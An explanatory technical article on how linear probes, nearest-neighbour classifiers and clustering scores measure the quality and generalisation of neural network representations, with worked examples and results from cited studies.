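# Clustering, nearest-neighbour and linear-probe measures of how well a neural representation generalises

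## What it means for a representation to generalise

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using weights set by training and passes a new list to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score per class. The list produced for an input at any layer in between is the network's representation, or embedding, of that input. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional image network, produces 2,048 numbers just before its class scores, and ViT-B/16, an image transformer, produces 768.

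A transformer cuts an image into patches, or a text into tokens, and each layer outputs one vector per piece, so researchers have to choose how to get a single vector for the whole input. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, used the vector of a special extra token that stands for the whole image. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, averaged over the patches instead. They also read vectors at eight points inside each layer and found that the final layer's output, which is the usual choice, was often not the best. Any claim about a model's representation therefore depends on where in the model it was read.

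These vectors matter because companies and universities now train large networks once, on a great deal of data, and others reuse the vectors without further training. A trained network whose weights stay fixed is called a frozen encoder. One example is DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Its training was self-supervised, which means that it learned from images without human labels, for instance by matching two views of the same picture. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that one frozen copy, with small task-specific parts on top, beat specialised fine-tuned systems at object detection and image segmentation. A single pass through the frozen network can then serve several tasks, which saves a lot of computation, especially on small devices. The paper also points to fields such as histopathology and astronomy, which have many images but few labels.

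### Distance between vectors

A useful network should place similar inputs near each other, which requires a definition of "near". Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions.

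Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different nearest neighbours. For example, with x = (1, 2), y = (2, 4) and z = (2, 1), z is nearer to x by Euclidean distance (1.41, against 2.24 for y). By cosine similarity, y is nearer (1, against 0.8 for z) because it lies in the same direction as x. If every vector is first rescaled to length 1, both measures rank neighbours in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. Marks and colleagues used Euclidean distance, while the standard recipe in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) uses cosine similarity.

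Euclidean distance is also sensitive to the scale of each coordinate. If one coordinate runs into the hundreds while the rest stay below 1, it almost entirely determines the distance. Feature normalisation removes this problem by rescaling each coordinate before testing, for example to mean zero and unit variance.

### Four results that go by the same name

Researchers use "generalisation" for at least four different results, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

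The oldest meaning of generalisation is accuracy on new examples of the training classes. For example, a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs is tested on photographs of other cats and dogs. The generalisation gap, training accuracy minus test accuracy on the same classes, measures generalisation in this sense. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, call it "weak generalization", since the network only has to interpolate between examples of classes it was trained on.

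A harder test of generalisation is whether a representation separates classes that the network never trained on. The classes in the training or fine-tuning set are called seen, and the rest unseen. For example, a model might learn to tell stags from polar bears by the background, foliage or snow. It would classify both perfectly but confuse reindeer with grizzly bears, which appear in similar scenery. A model that had also learned to detect antlers and claws could separate the new animals too.

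Dyballa and colleagues took six image networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further on 15 classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs. ImageNet's classes overlap heavily with those of CIFAR-100, so for the unseen classes they held back five kinds of flower, having found no flower species among ImageNet's classes. All six networks reached between 92% and 97% accuracy on the 15 seen classes. A linear classifier trained on their vectors for the five unseen classes reached between 67% and 90%, depending on the network.

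A third meaning is performance on other datasets or in other styles. *Contextures* (2025) defines out-of-distribution generalisation as whether a model trained on one distribution of data still performs well on another. It distinguishes research on transferring a model to a new domain from research on making a model robust to the change. Marks and colleagues instead classify shifts by what changes. In a category shift, the classes are new, as when a network trained on ImageNet is tested on bird species or on plant and animal families. In a style shift, the classes are the same but the images look different, such as clipart, paintings or sketches instead of photographs.

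It also matters whether the data distribution shifts for the encoder alone or for the classifier too. The usual practice, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), is to train the encoder on one large dataset, fit a linear classifier on a second (say, the training images of CIFAR-10), and score it on held-out images from that second dataset. The distribution then shifts only for the encoder. Odonnat and colleagues also ran a harsher test, in which they fitted the classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images and scored it on blurred, noisy or snowy ones. A score from one design is rather weak evidence of performance in the other.

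Finally, a representation can be judged by accuracy after fine-tuning, which means training the whole network further on a new labelled task. This training changes the vectors, so the result measures how good a starting point the weights were. A model can have badly organised vectors and still fine-tune well. According to the *Cookbook*, the researchers who made fine-tuning popular again as a test mainly argued that the accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen vectors was uncorrelated with accuracy after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is sometimes used instead to prepare a network for testing. Dyballa and colleagues fine-tuned their networks, then tested the resulting vectors without further changes, so their results concern unseen classes.

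### Why researchers rely on proxies

Ideally, researchers would test a representation on every task that people will later want it for, but nobody knows what those tasks are. Marks and colleagues point out that the possible evaluations are endless, and that researchers therefore use proxy metrics, which are scores on tasks they can run now, as a substitute for testing on every task.

Testing a representation takes a lot of compute even when the tasks are known. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, note that public repositories now hold too many models to test them all. Marks and colleagues estimate that, on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, full fine-tuning took 94 GPU-hours, a linear classifier on frozen vectors 36, and nearest-neighbour classification 0.6, excluding the processor time for the neighbour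 search. At these rates, fine-tuning the 260 models that Arputharaj and colleagues compared would take more than 24,000 GPU-hours on ImageNet alone, against about 156 for nearest neighbours. Some fine-tuning recipes take even more, and the *Cookbook* puts those that fine-tune on a larger version of ImageNet first at between a fifth and twice the compute of the original pre-training.

The linear classifier's 36 hours seems long for a test that is supposed to need little compute, but it covers 100 passes over the data and makes sense if the network recomputes every vector on each pass. Computing the vectors once and storing them takes far less compute, and Odonnat and colleagues were able to run more than 144,000 such tests.

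### Three measures and the labels they need

The three most common kinds of low-compute test are linear probes, k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifiers and clustering. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained with labels on frozen representations and scored on held-out examples. It tests whether flat boundaries can separate the classes. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (2026) describes this as how "linearly accessible" the information is. A kNN classifier gives a new point the majority label among its k nearest labelled points, so it tests whether close neighbours belong to the same class. Clustering groups the vectors without using labels. An external score then compares the groups with the true classes, while an internal score, such as the silhouette, uses only distances to measure how compact and well separated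 the groups are.

| Measure | Where labels come in |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | To train the classifier, then to score it on held-out examples |
| kNN classifier | Labels of the stored examples vote; held-out labels score the result |
| Neighbour label agreement (average share of a point's k nearest neighbours with its own label) | After the neighbour search, to count the matches |
| External clustering score | After the clustering, to mark the groups |
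| Internal clustering score | Nowhere |
| Full fine-tuning | To train every weight in the network, then to score it |

The last two clustering rows need a qualification in practice. The common k-means algorithm requires the number of clusters in advance, and Dyballa and colleagues set it to the true number of unseen classes. That is a small piece of label information, but someone with only unlabelled images would not have it. The silhouette is also label-free only when its groups come from clustering. Some researchers use the true classes as the groups instead, which requires every label.

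Many authors call kNN "unsupervised", which can mislead. For example, *Momentum Contrastive Learning with Enhanced Negative Sampling and Hard Negative Filtering* (2025) describes kNN classification as a measure taken "in an unsupervised setting". This seems to mean that the method trains nothing, but it still needs labels. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, the first model in the line that led to DINOv3, the procedure is to store the vectors of the new task's training images, find the 20 nearest to each test image, and let their labels vote. Dyballa and colleagues also say "unsupervised", with better reason, because they measured neighbour label agreement, which uses labels only to score the result. The *Cookbook* lists kNN under evaluation with labels, and Arputharaj and colleagues class kNN, probes and clustering scores alike as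 label-dependent.

### Reading a rank correlation

Researchers need to check a proxy against the measure it stands in for. They usually test whether both rank models in the same order, because someone choosing an encoder needs to know which is best but not its exact score. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between each model's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated orders.

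The five models below, from Marks and colleagues, are all ViT-B/16 networks but differ in their pre-training. The task is to identify which of 1,103 biological families the plant or animal in an iNaturalist photograph belongs to. Figures are accuracy in per cent, with ranks in brackets, and the kNN and probe scores use normalised features.

| Model | kNN | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
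| DINO | 79.1 (1) | 83.7 (3) | 94.3 (4) |
| MILAN | 78.6 (2) | 85.5 (1) | 96.0 (2) |
| BEiT v2 | 68.2 (3) | 83.8 (2) | 96.3 (1) |
| EVA | 54.4 (4) | 76.2 (4) | 95.0 (3) |
| MaskFeat | 35.2 (5) | 57.4 (5) | 90.0 (5) |

(The caption in the paper calls these top-1 accuracies. They are probably top-5, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's five best guesses, because repeat runs elsewhere in the paper put another model's probe on this task at about 47% where the main table has about 73%. The arithmetic below works either way.)

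The rank differences between kNN and the linear probe are −2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. For kNN and fine-tuning, the squares add up to 14, which gives a correlation of 0.3. The probe and fine-tuning agree most closely, with a correlation of 0.8.

The example also shows that the coefficient ignores how far apart the models are. DINO leads MaskFeat by 44 points on kNN and by about 4 after fine-tuning, but MaskFeat ranks last in both columns. BEiT v2 beats DINO on the probe by a tenth of a point, less than the 0.14-point standard deviation that Marks and colleagues found when they repeated one model's probe on this dataset with different random seeds. With only five models, noise of that size can noticeably change the coefficient. If DINO had beaten BEiT v2, the correlation between kNN and the probe would have been 0.9.

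Rank correlations are steadier when computed over more models. Across 26 models, Marks and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.99 between kNN and probe accuracy on ImageNet with normalised features. The rank correlation between ImageNet scores and results on eleven other datasets averaged 0.85 for the probe and 0.84 for kNN, a difference too small to choose between them. These correlations reflect only the order of the models. On some datasets, such as the bird photographs of CUB, accuracy fell far below its ImageNet level while the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

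## How linear probes score a representation

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer of an image network and recorded each one's error rate. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, because fitting a probe leaves the network unchanged. Hewitt and Liang (2019) report in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that two groups working on language independently introduced the same idea.

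A linear probe measures how much of the class information in a representation a linear classifier can use, which may be far less than the representation contains. Raw pixels contain at least as much information about the class as any later layer, because a layer cannot add information about the input. But a probe on ResNet-50's input pixels misclassified 99% of ImageNet validation images, while a probe on its final block misclassified 31%. The error fell almost steadily across the layers in between.

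### Fitting the probe

The researcher freezes the network, runs every training image through it once and stores the resulting feature vectors. N images with d features each give an N × d matrix X. The labels for K classes form an N × K matrix Y, where each row has a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0s elsewhere. The probe is a d × K weight matrix W and a bias b of K numbers. For a feature vector x, it computes the K scores Wᵀx + b and predicts the class with the highest score.

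Linear probes train much faster on stored representation vectors than on vectors recomputed from the images each time. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second with ResNet-50, but could read 6,000 stored vectors a second from disk. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, estimate that storing the vectors cuts probing on ImageNet from roughly 100 GPU-hours to 10 minutes. However, the probe then cannot be trained on randomly altered copies of each image, which lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point on average.

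There are two common ways to fit W and b. Logistic regression turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. It then minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the right class. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Ridge regression treats the 0s and 1s in Y as numbers to predict and minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖². Its solution is a formula:

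W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and subtracting the mean from each column of X and Y beforehand removes the need for a separate bias term. The penalty λ discourages large weights. Logistic regression usually includes the same kind of penalty, called "weight decay".

Researchers choose λ by fitting probes with several values and keeping the one that does best on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test data. Dubois and colleagues tuned six settings for each model, including learning rate, weight decay and batch size, over 30 rounds on a tenth of ImageNet. Many papers tune less carefully. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularisation, optimiser, early stopping, the handling of unequal class sizes and the train/test split among the choices that affect a probe's result.

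### What weights can do that distances cannot

Suppose each vector has two features. The first is image brightness, which runs from 0 to 100 and is unrelated to the class. The second is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Given a labelled cat at (10, 1) and a labelled dog at (30, −1), a new cat at (28, 1) is 18 units from the labelled cat and 2.8 from the dog, so its nearest neighbour has the wrong label. A probe with weight 0 on brightness and 1 on the second feature classifies all three correctly.

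Feature normalisation would fix this example, but it helps much less when there are many irrelevant features. With 100 of them, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, the squared distance between two random vectors is about 200, with a standard deviation of 28. The cat-or-dog feature adds only 4 when the classes differ, so nearest neighbours depend almost entirely on noise. A probe can still put all its weight on the one useful feature if it is trained on enough labelled examples.

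A linear probe can draw only flat boundaries, so if one class surrounds another like a ring, no linear probe on those two features can separate them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which a curved (kernel) probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes in several languages. A low linear score therefore does not show that the information is absent. But if a more flexible probe can approximate any function, a high score may reflect the probe's own power rather than the representation, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026).

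### Invariance to linear maps

Now replace every vector x with Ax, where A is any invertible d × d matrix. This can rotate the space, stretch it or mix the features together, but it destroys nothing, since A⁻¹ undoes it. Any probe W on the old vectors has an exact twin on the new ones, with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀW:

((A⁻¹)ᵀW)ᵀAx = WᵀA⁻¹Ax = Wᵀx

The twin gives every input the same scores. The two sets of vectors therefore allow exactly the same classifiers, and without a penalty the best probe has the same predictions and the same accuracy on both. The least-squares formula confirms this. The new data matrix is XAᵀ, and putting it into the formula with λ = 0 gives new weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹W, so the predictions XAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹W equal XW again. (This assumes more examples than features and no redundant features. Otherwise XᵀX has no inverse and many probes fit equally well.)

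Most invertible linear maps change the distances between vectors. Two encoders whose vectors differ only by a stretch along some directions will get the same score from an unpenalised linear probe, but they may have quite different nearest neighbours and clusters.

A ridge penalty makes a linear probe's results depend on the scale of the features. If every feature shrinks to a tenth of its size, the probe needs weights ten times larger to produce the same outputs, which makes the penalty on the squared weights 100 times larger. This has the same effect as keeping the original features and multiplying the penalty strength λ by 100. Among linear transformations of the features, only rotations and reflections leave a ridge probe's predictions unchanged. Without the penalty, nearly redundant features can make the least-squares solution unstable, an artefact that Arputharaj and colleagues found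 in their own probe scores.

A poorly chosen penalty can badly distort a comparison. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated drawings of simple scenes and fitted ridge probes to predict the positions of four people and two animals. They compared DINOv3 with an untrained copy that had random weights. With the same fixed penalty for both, the probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions from the trained network's vectors and 33% from the random network's. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the random network's figure to 66%. The random network's features vary less, so the fixed penalty had lowered its score more.

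### When almost any labelling is separable

A probe on a random network can do well partly because high-dimensional spaces are easy to divide. Thomas Cover worked out how easy in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions with no special alignments (in a plane, no three on one line), and label each point + or − at will. There are 2ᴺ possible labellings. The number that a flat boundary can separate is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

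where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put one class on each diagonal. Add a third feature that lifts the points out of a single plane, and the count becomes 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, so a flat boundary can now separate every labelling.

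For larger numbers, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes hosted by New York University, approximates the separable share as ½[1 + erf((2D − N)/√(2N))], where D = d + 1 is the number of weights including the bias, and erf is the error function, which runs from −1 to 1. For 100 points, the share is about 2% with 40 weights, 50% with 50 and 98% with 60. The jump gets sharper as N grows, and it is always at two examples per weight.

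A linear probe on ResNet-50's 2,048 features can perfectly fit any two-way labelling of up to 2,049 images, including labels from coin flips, and half of all two-way labellings of 4,098 images. ImageNet's training set is far larger than that, with more than a million images. But a probe can fit any two-way labelling of 500 medical scans, so 100% training accuracy on them would not be evidence of a good encoder.

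Testing a probe on held-out data reveals overfitting, because a probe that has fitted coin-flip labels perfectly will still score about 50% on new examples. Alain and Bengio preferred validation error for this reason. They also kept only 1,000 randomly chosen features from layers of the Inception v3 image network that could have more than 400,000.

### Control tasks

A probe can score well on held-out data by memorising something that recurs there. Hewitt and Liang studied this problem with ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. They also built a control task, in which each distinct word gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's tag, but this also works on new sentences because most words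 recur. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. It was barely more accurate on the real task but had a much larger capacity to memorise. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point.

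Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe partly relied on this. Probes on the vectors of an untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy, so accuracy alone barely distinguished trained representations from untrained ones.

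*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are an unnatural exercise in memorising, because a word like "love" always has the same tag in them but can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that the representation can still matter to the control task even when the tags are random. The same explanation seems to me to fit Hewitt and Liang's layer results, because how easily a probe can memorise depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

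The random label must be assigned to something that appears in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to vectors taken from a language model's written reasoning. The probes predict which of these vectors will lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control gives every vector at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, the two language models tested.

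### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how hard the labels are to learn. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A good probe therefore shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe too, so the total must include the bits needed to describe it.

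The online code handles this by sending labels in blocks. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with no probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. For example, take 1,000 examples in two classes, with a first block of 100 that costs 100 bits. If a probe trained on those 100 gives the right label a probability of 0.9 each time, the other 900 labels cost 137 bits. If it manages only 0.6, they cost 663. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000, but one needed far fewer labels to get there.

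The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes these two as the standard methods.

Voita and Titov tested both on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. The figures below are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
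|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. On layer 1, accuracy differed by 6 points and code length by a factor of five. The variational code gave the same pattern. Code lengths were stable across ten probe designs, but accuracy varied.

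### Poor separability or too few labels

A probe can fail because the classes are not linearly separable in the encoder's vectors, or because it had too few labels to find a good boundary. Dubois and colleagues split the test error into parts to distinguish these causes, and measured each part for 169 models on ImageNet.

For example, the error of a linear probe on RotNet, an early self-supervised model trained to predict how far an image has been rotated, has four parts. A ResNet-50 trained end to end with labels misclassified 0.85% of its own training images. This is the approximation error, the part due to the architecture. A linear probe on RotNet's ResNet-50 misclassified 37.1% of the images it was fitted on, and the extra 36.2 points are the usability error. Dubois and colleagues then refitted the probe without 50,000 of the training images and scored it on those. The error rose by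 21.7 points, which is the probe generalisation error, because only the encoder had seen these images. On the test images, which were new to both, the error rose by another 0.2 points, the encoder generalisation error.

| Model | Approximation | Usability | Probe generalisation | Encoder generalisation | Total error | Error with 3 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotNet, ResNet-50 | 0.9 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 0.2 | 59.0 | 94 |
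| DINO, ResNet-50 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 3.3 | 25.8 | 64 |
| SwAV, wide ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 19.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 | 63 |
| MSN, ViT-L/16 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 12.6 | 8.0 | 25.7 | 37 |

DINO's 33-point lead over RotNet comes entirely from usability. More labels could not make up the difference, because RotNet's probe misclassifies over a third of the images it was trained on. DINO's probe fits almost all of its training images, and most of its remaining error comes from the limited number of labels. Across the field, reductions in usability error drove the improvements between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalisation has since been the largest part of the error.

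The self-supervised models SwAV and MSN score within two percentage points of each other when linear probes are trained on all of ImageNet's labels. With three labels per class, the error rate is 37% for MSN and 63% for SwAV. In each of the five architecture groups that Dubois and colleagues compared, a different model scored best with three labels per class than with all the labels. A probe score from a large labelled set can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will do with few labels.

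A probe's score depends partly on the representation's dimension, as Cover's count would suggest. Extra features make the classes easier to separate, but they also help the probe fit chance patterns in the training set. When Dubois and colleagues took 384 features instead of 1,536 from a small vision transformer trained with a method called MUGS, full-data accuracy fell only from 77.3% to 77.0%, while accuracy with three labels per class rose from 49.6% to 57.9%.

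The split applies only when the encoder's pre-training data included the probe's training images, so it does not cover the common case of probing an encoder on a new dataset.

### Random features and recent doubts

A linear probe may score well on held-out data even if training the network contributed little. Kutluozen and colleagues showed this in a simulation where the true factors were two numbers. A linear probe could read both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network's features once the network was about 100 units wide. This agrees with older theory, which implies that nearly any smooth quantity can be read linearly from enough random features.

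They proposed running the regression backwards as well, predicting the vectors from the factors, to measure how much of the representation the factors account for. In the simulation, the backward fit explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's features and 99% in those of a network trained with a strong weight penalty. For DINOv3 on the drawn scenes, it explained 18%, against 2% for the random copy. The twelve positions are thus easy to read from DINOv3's vectors but explain a modest share of their variance. Larger DINOv3 models scored higher on the forward probe and lower on the backward fit.

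Someone who needs a classifier for data like the training data can use the held-out score as it stands, whatever produced it. The backward score is more relevant to claims about how a network organises its inputs, but it can mislead too, since it is also low for a factor that the network encodes faithfully along a curve.

A probe's score is most likely to mislead when the data change. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same scene layouts in an underwater style and a western style, fitted probes on one and tested them on the other. For DINOv3, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the random network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The trained network's directions partly carried over to the new style, but the predicted values did not. Without recalibration on the new style, the predictions were far worse than guessing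 the average position every time. After recalibration on half of the new images, the probe explained 16% of the variance when transferred one way between the styles and 31% the other way.

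## How nearest neighbours score a representation

Unlike a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour test requires no training. It directly uses the distances between the encoder's output vectors, so encoders that place inputs of the same class close together score higher.

### Two formulas

The kNN classifier needs a bank, which is a stored set of representations with known labels. For a new vector x, it finds the k nearest vectors in the bank and predicts

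ŷ(x) = the class c with the largest Σⱼ αⱼ [yⱼ = c]

Here j runs over the k neighbours, yⱼ is the label of neighbour j, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weight of neighbour j's vote is αⱼ, which is 1 for every neighbour in a majority vote. The score is the share of held-out examples that the classifier gets right.

Many papers use a weighted vote instead. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, set αⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ), where sⱼ is the cosine similarity between x and neighbour j, and the temperature τ is 0.07. At this temperature, a neighbour at similarity 0.9 counts about 4 times as much as one at 0.8 and about 300 times as much as one at 0.5. They could therefore use k = 200 without distant neighbours determining many predictions.

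*Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026) adapts this vote to proteins that can occur in several parts of a cell at once. It adds up the neighbours' weighted labels, rescales the totals to between 0 and 1, and predicts every location that scores above 0.5. It classifies each vector in turn using all the others as the bank, so it needs no separate test set.

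Neighbour label agreement involves no prediction. It is

A = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ [yⱼ = yᵢ]

where i runs over all N points and j over the k nearest neighbours of i, not counting i itself. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) calls this quantity the neighbourhood overlap with the ground truth, and notes that it matches an older measure, the "neighboring hit". The same paper also compares two layers this way, by counting the neighbours that a point has in both.

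Accuracy and agreement can differ a lot. Suppose 12 of a point's 30 neighbours share its class and two other classes supply 9 each. The vote is right, but the point's agreement is only 0.4. In a two-class task, if every point has 14 neighbours of its own class and 16 of the other, accuracy is 0 and agreement is 0.47. Agreement can also keep rising after accuracy reaches 100%, because it measures how mixed each neighbourhood is.

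The two scores often come from different data as well. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, measured agreement on 90,000 ImageNet photographs from the networks' training set, 300 from each of 300 classes. High agreement on these photographs may partly result from the network having fitted them during training, so it is weaker evidence about new images than accuracy on held-out examples.

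### Choosing k, the distance and the bank

With a small k, one odd or mislabelled neighbour can change a prediction, while a large k brings in more distant neighbours, which are more likely to belong to other classes. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* tried several values and found that 20 was best for most runs. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) used 10, while *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) took a majority vote and reported the better result of k = 10 and k = 20. Choosing k on the same images that produce the score inflates the score slightly, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between papers means little.

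Rotating all the vectors, shifting them together or rescaling them by one factor leaves Euclidean neighbours unchanged. Doimo notes that other invertible linear maps can change the neighbours, even though they leave an unpenalised probe's score the same. With cosine similarity, even adding the same vector to every point can change which points are nearest.

A sensible distance for finding neighbours is the one used to train the encoder. Wu and colleagues trained a network to tell each image from every other by cosine similarity, with the same temperature of 0.07 as in the nearest-neighbour vote. On CIFAR-10, its vectors gave 80.8% accuracy with nearest neighbours and 75.4% with a linear classifier. When they instead trained the network with a separate weight vector for each image, the figures fell to 63.0% and 60.3%.

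Feature normalisation subtracts each coordinate's mean over the bank and divides by its standard deviation. This shrinks large-valued features, but it also magnifies features that hardly vary, some of which may be noise. Marks and colleagues found that normalisation helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all.

Whitening also removes the correlations between features. If two representations differ only by an invertible linear map, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they have the same Euclidean neighbours. A kNN test on whitened vectors therefore has the same invariance as the unpenalised probe. Whitening requires reliable estimates of all the correlations. For a test of copy detection, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* used 20,000 extra images to estimate them.

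The bank is usually the whole labelled training set, which for ImageNet means 1.28 million images. With 128 numbers per image, Wu and colleagues needed about 600 MB to store it and 20 milliseconds on one GPU to search it for each test image. Storing ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers per image would take 16 times as much space, roughly 10 GB. A larger bank usually helps because it brings the nearest labelled points closer to each test point, but in many dimensions that distance shrinks very slowly as the bank grows.

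### The ceiling and the chance level

If m other points share a point's label, at most m of its k nearest neighbours can match it, so its label agreement cannot exceed m/k when k is larger than m. With m = 100 and k = 500, the maximum is 0.20, even if those 100 points are the nearest. Doimo set k to 30, a tenth of the number of images per class, so agreement could still reach 1.

The chance level is the agreement expected if labels were unrelated to position. For K classes of equal size, it is (N/K − 1)/(N − 1), or about 1/K. With Doimo's 300 classes, it is about 0.003.

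With ten classes of 101 points each and k = 500, chance agreement is 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.20, so an agreement of 0.18 is four-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. At k = 30 the ceiling is 1, so the same 0.18 would be a bad result. Agreement figures at different values of k, or on datasets with different class sizes, are therefore not comparable until they are rescaled relative to chance and the ceiling.

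Unequal class sizes raise the chance level to roughly the sum of the squared class shares. If 90% of points belong to one class and 10% to another, randomly placed points score about 0.82.

kNN accuracy has no such ceiling. In the ten-class example, a point can have all 100 of its classmates among its 500 neighbours, with the other 400 spread over nine classes at about 44 each. The vote is then right although agreement is only 0.20. Small classes are at more risk. If a class has 20 labelled points in the bank and its neighbours in the space are much larger classes, a majority vote with k = 200 can outvote it everywhere. Weighting by similarity reduces this problem.

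An untrained network is a more demanding baseline than chance. On ImageNet, where chance accuracy is 0.1%, Wu and colleagues list 3.5% for nearest neighbours on a randomly initialised AlexNet, an early convolutional network. A linear classifier on the best layer of the same random network reached 17.1%, so random features raised the linear score much further above chance.

### The nearest neighbour and the best possible classifier

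Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes if inputs of different classes can have the same vector. Its error rate is called the Bayes error. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with unlimited labelled data, the error rate of the single nearest neighbour (k = 1) is at most twice the Bayes error.

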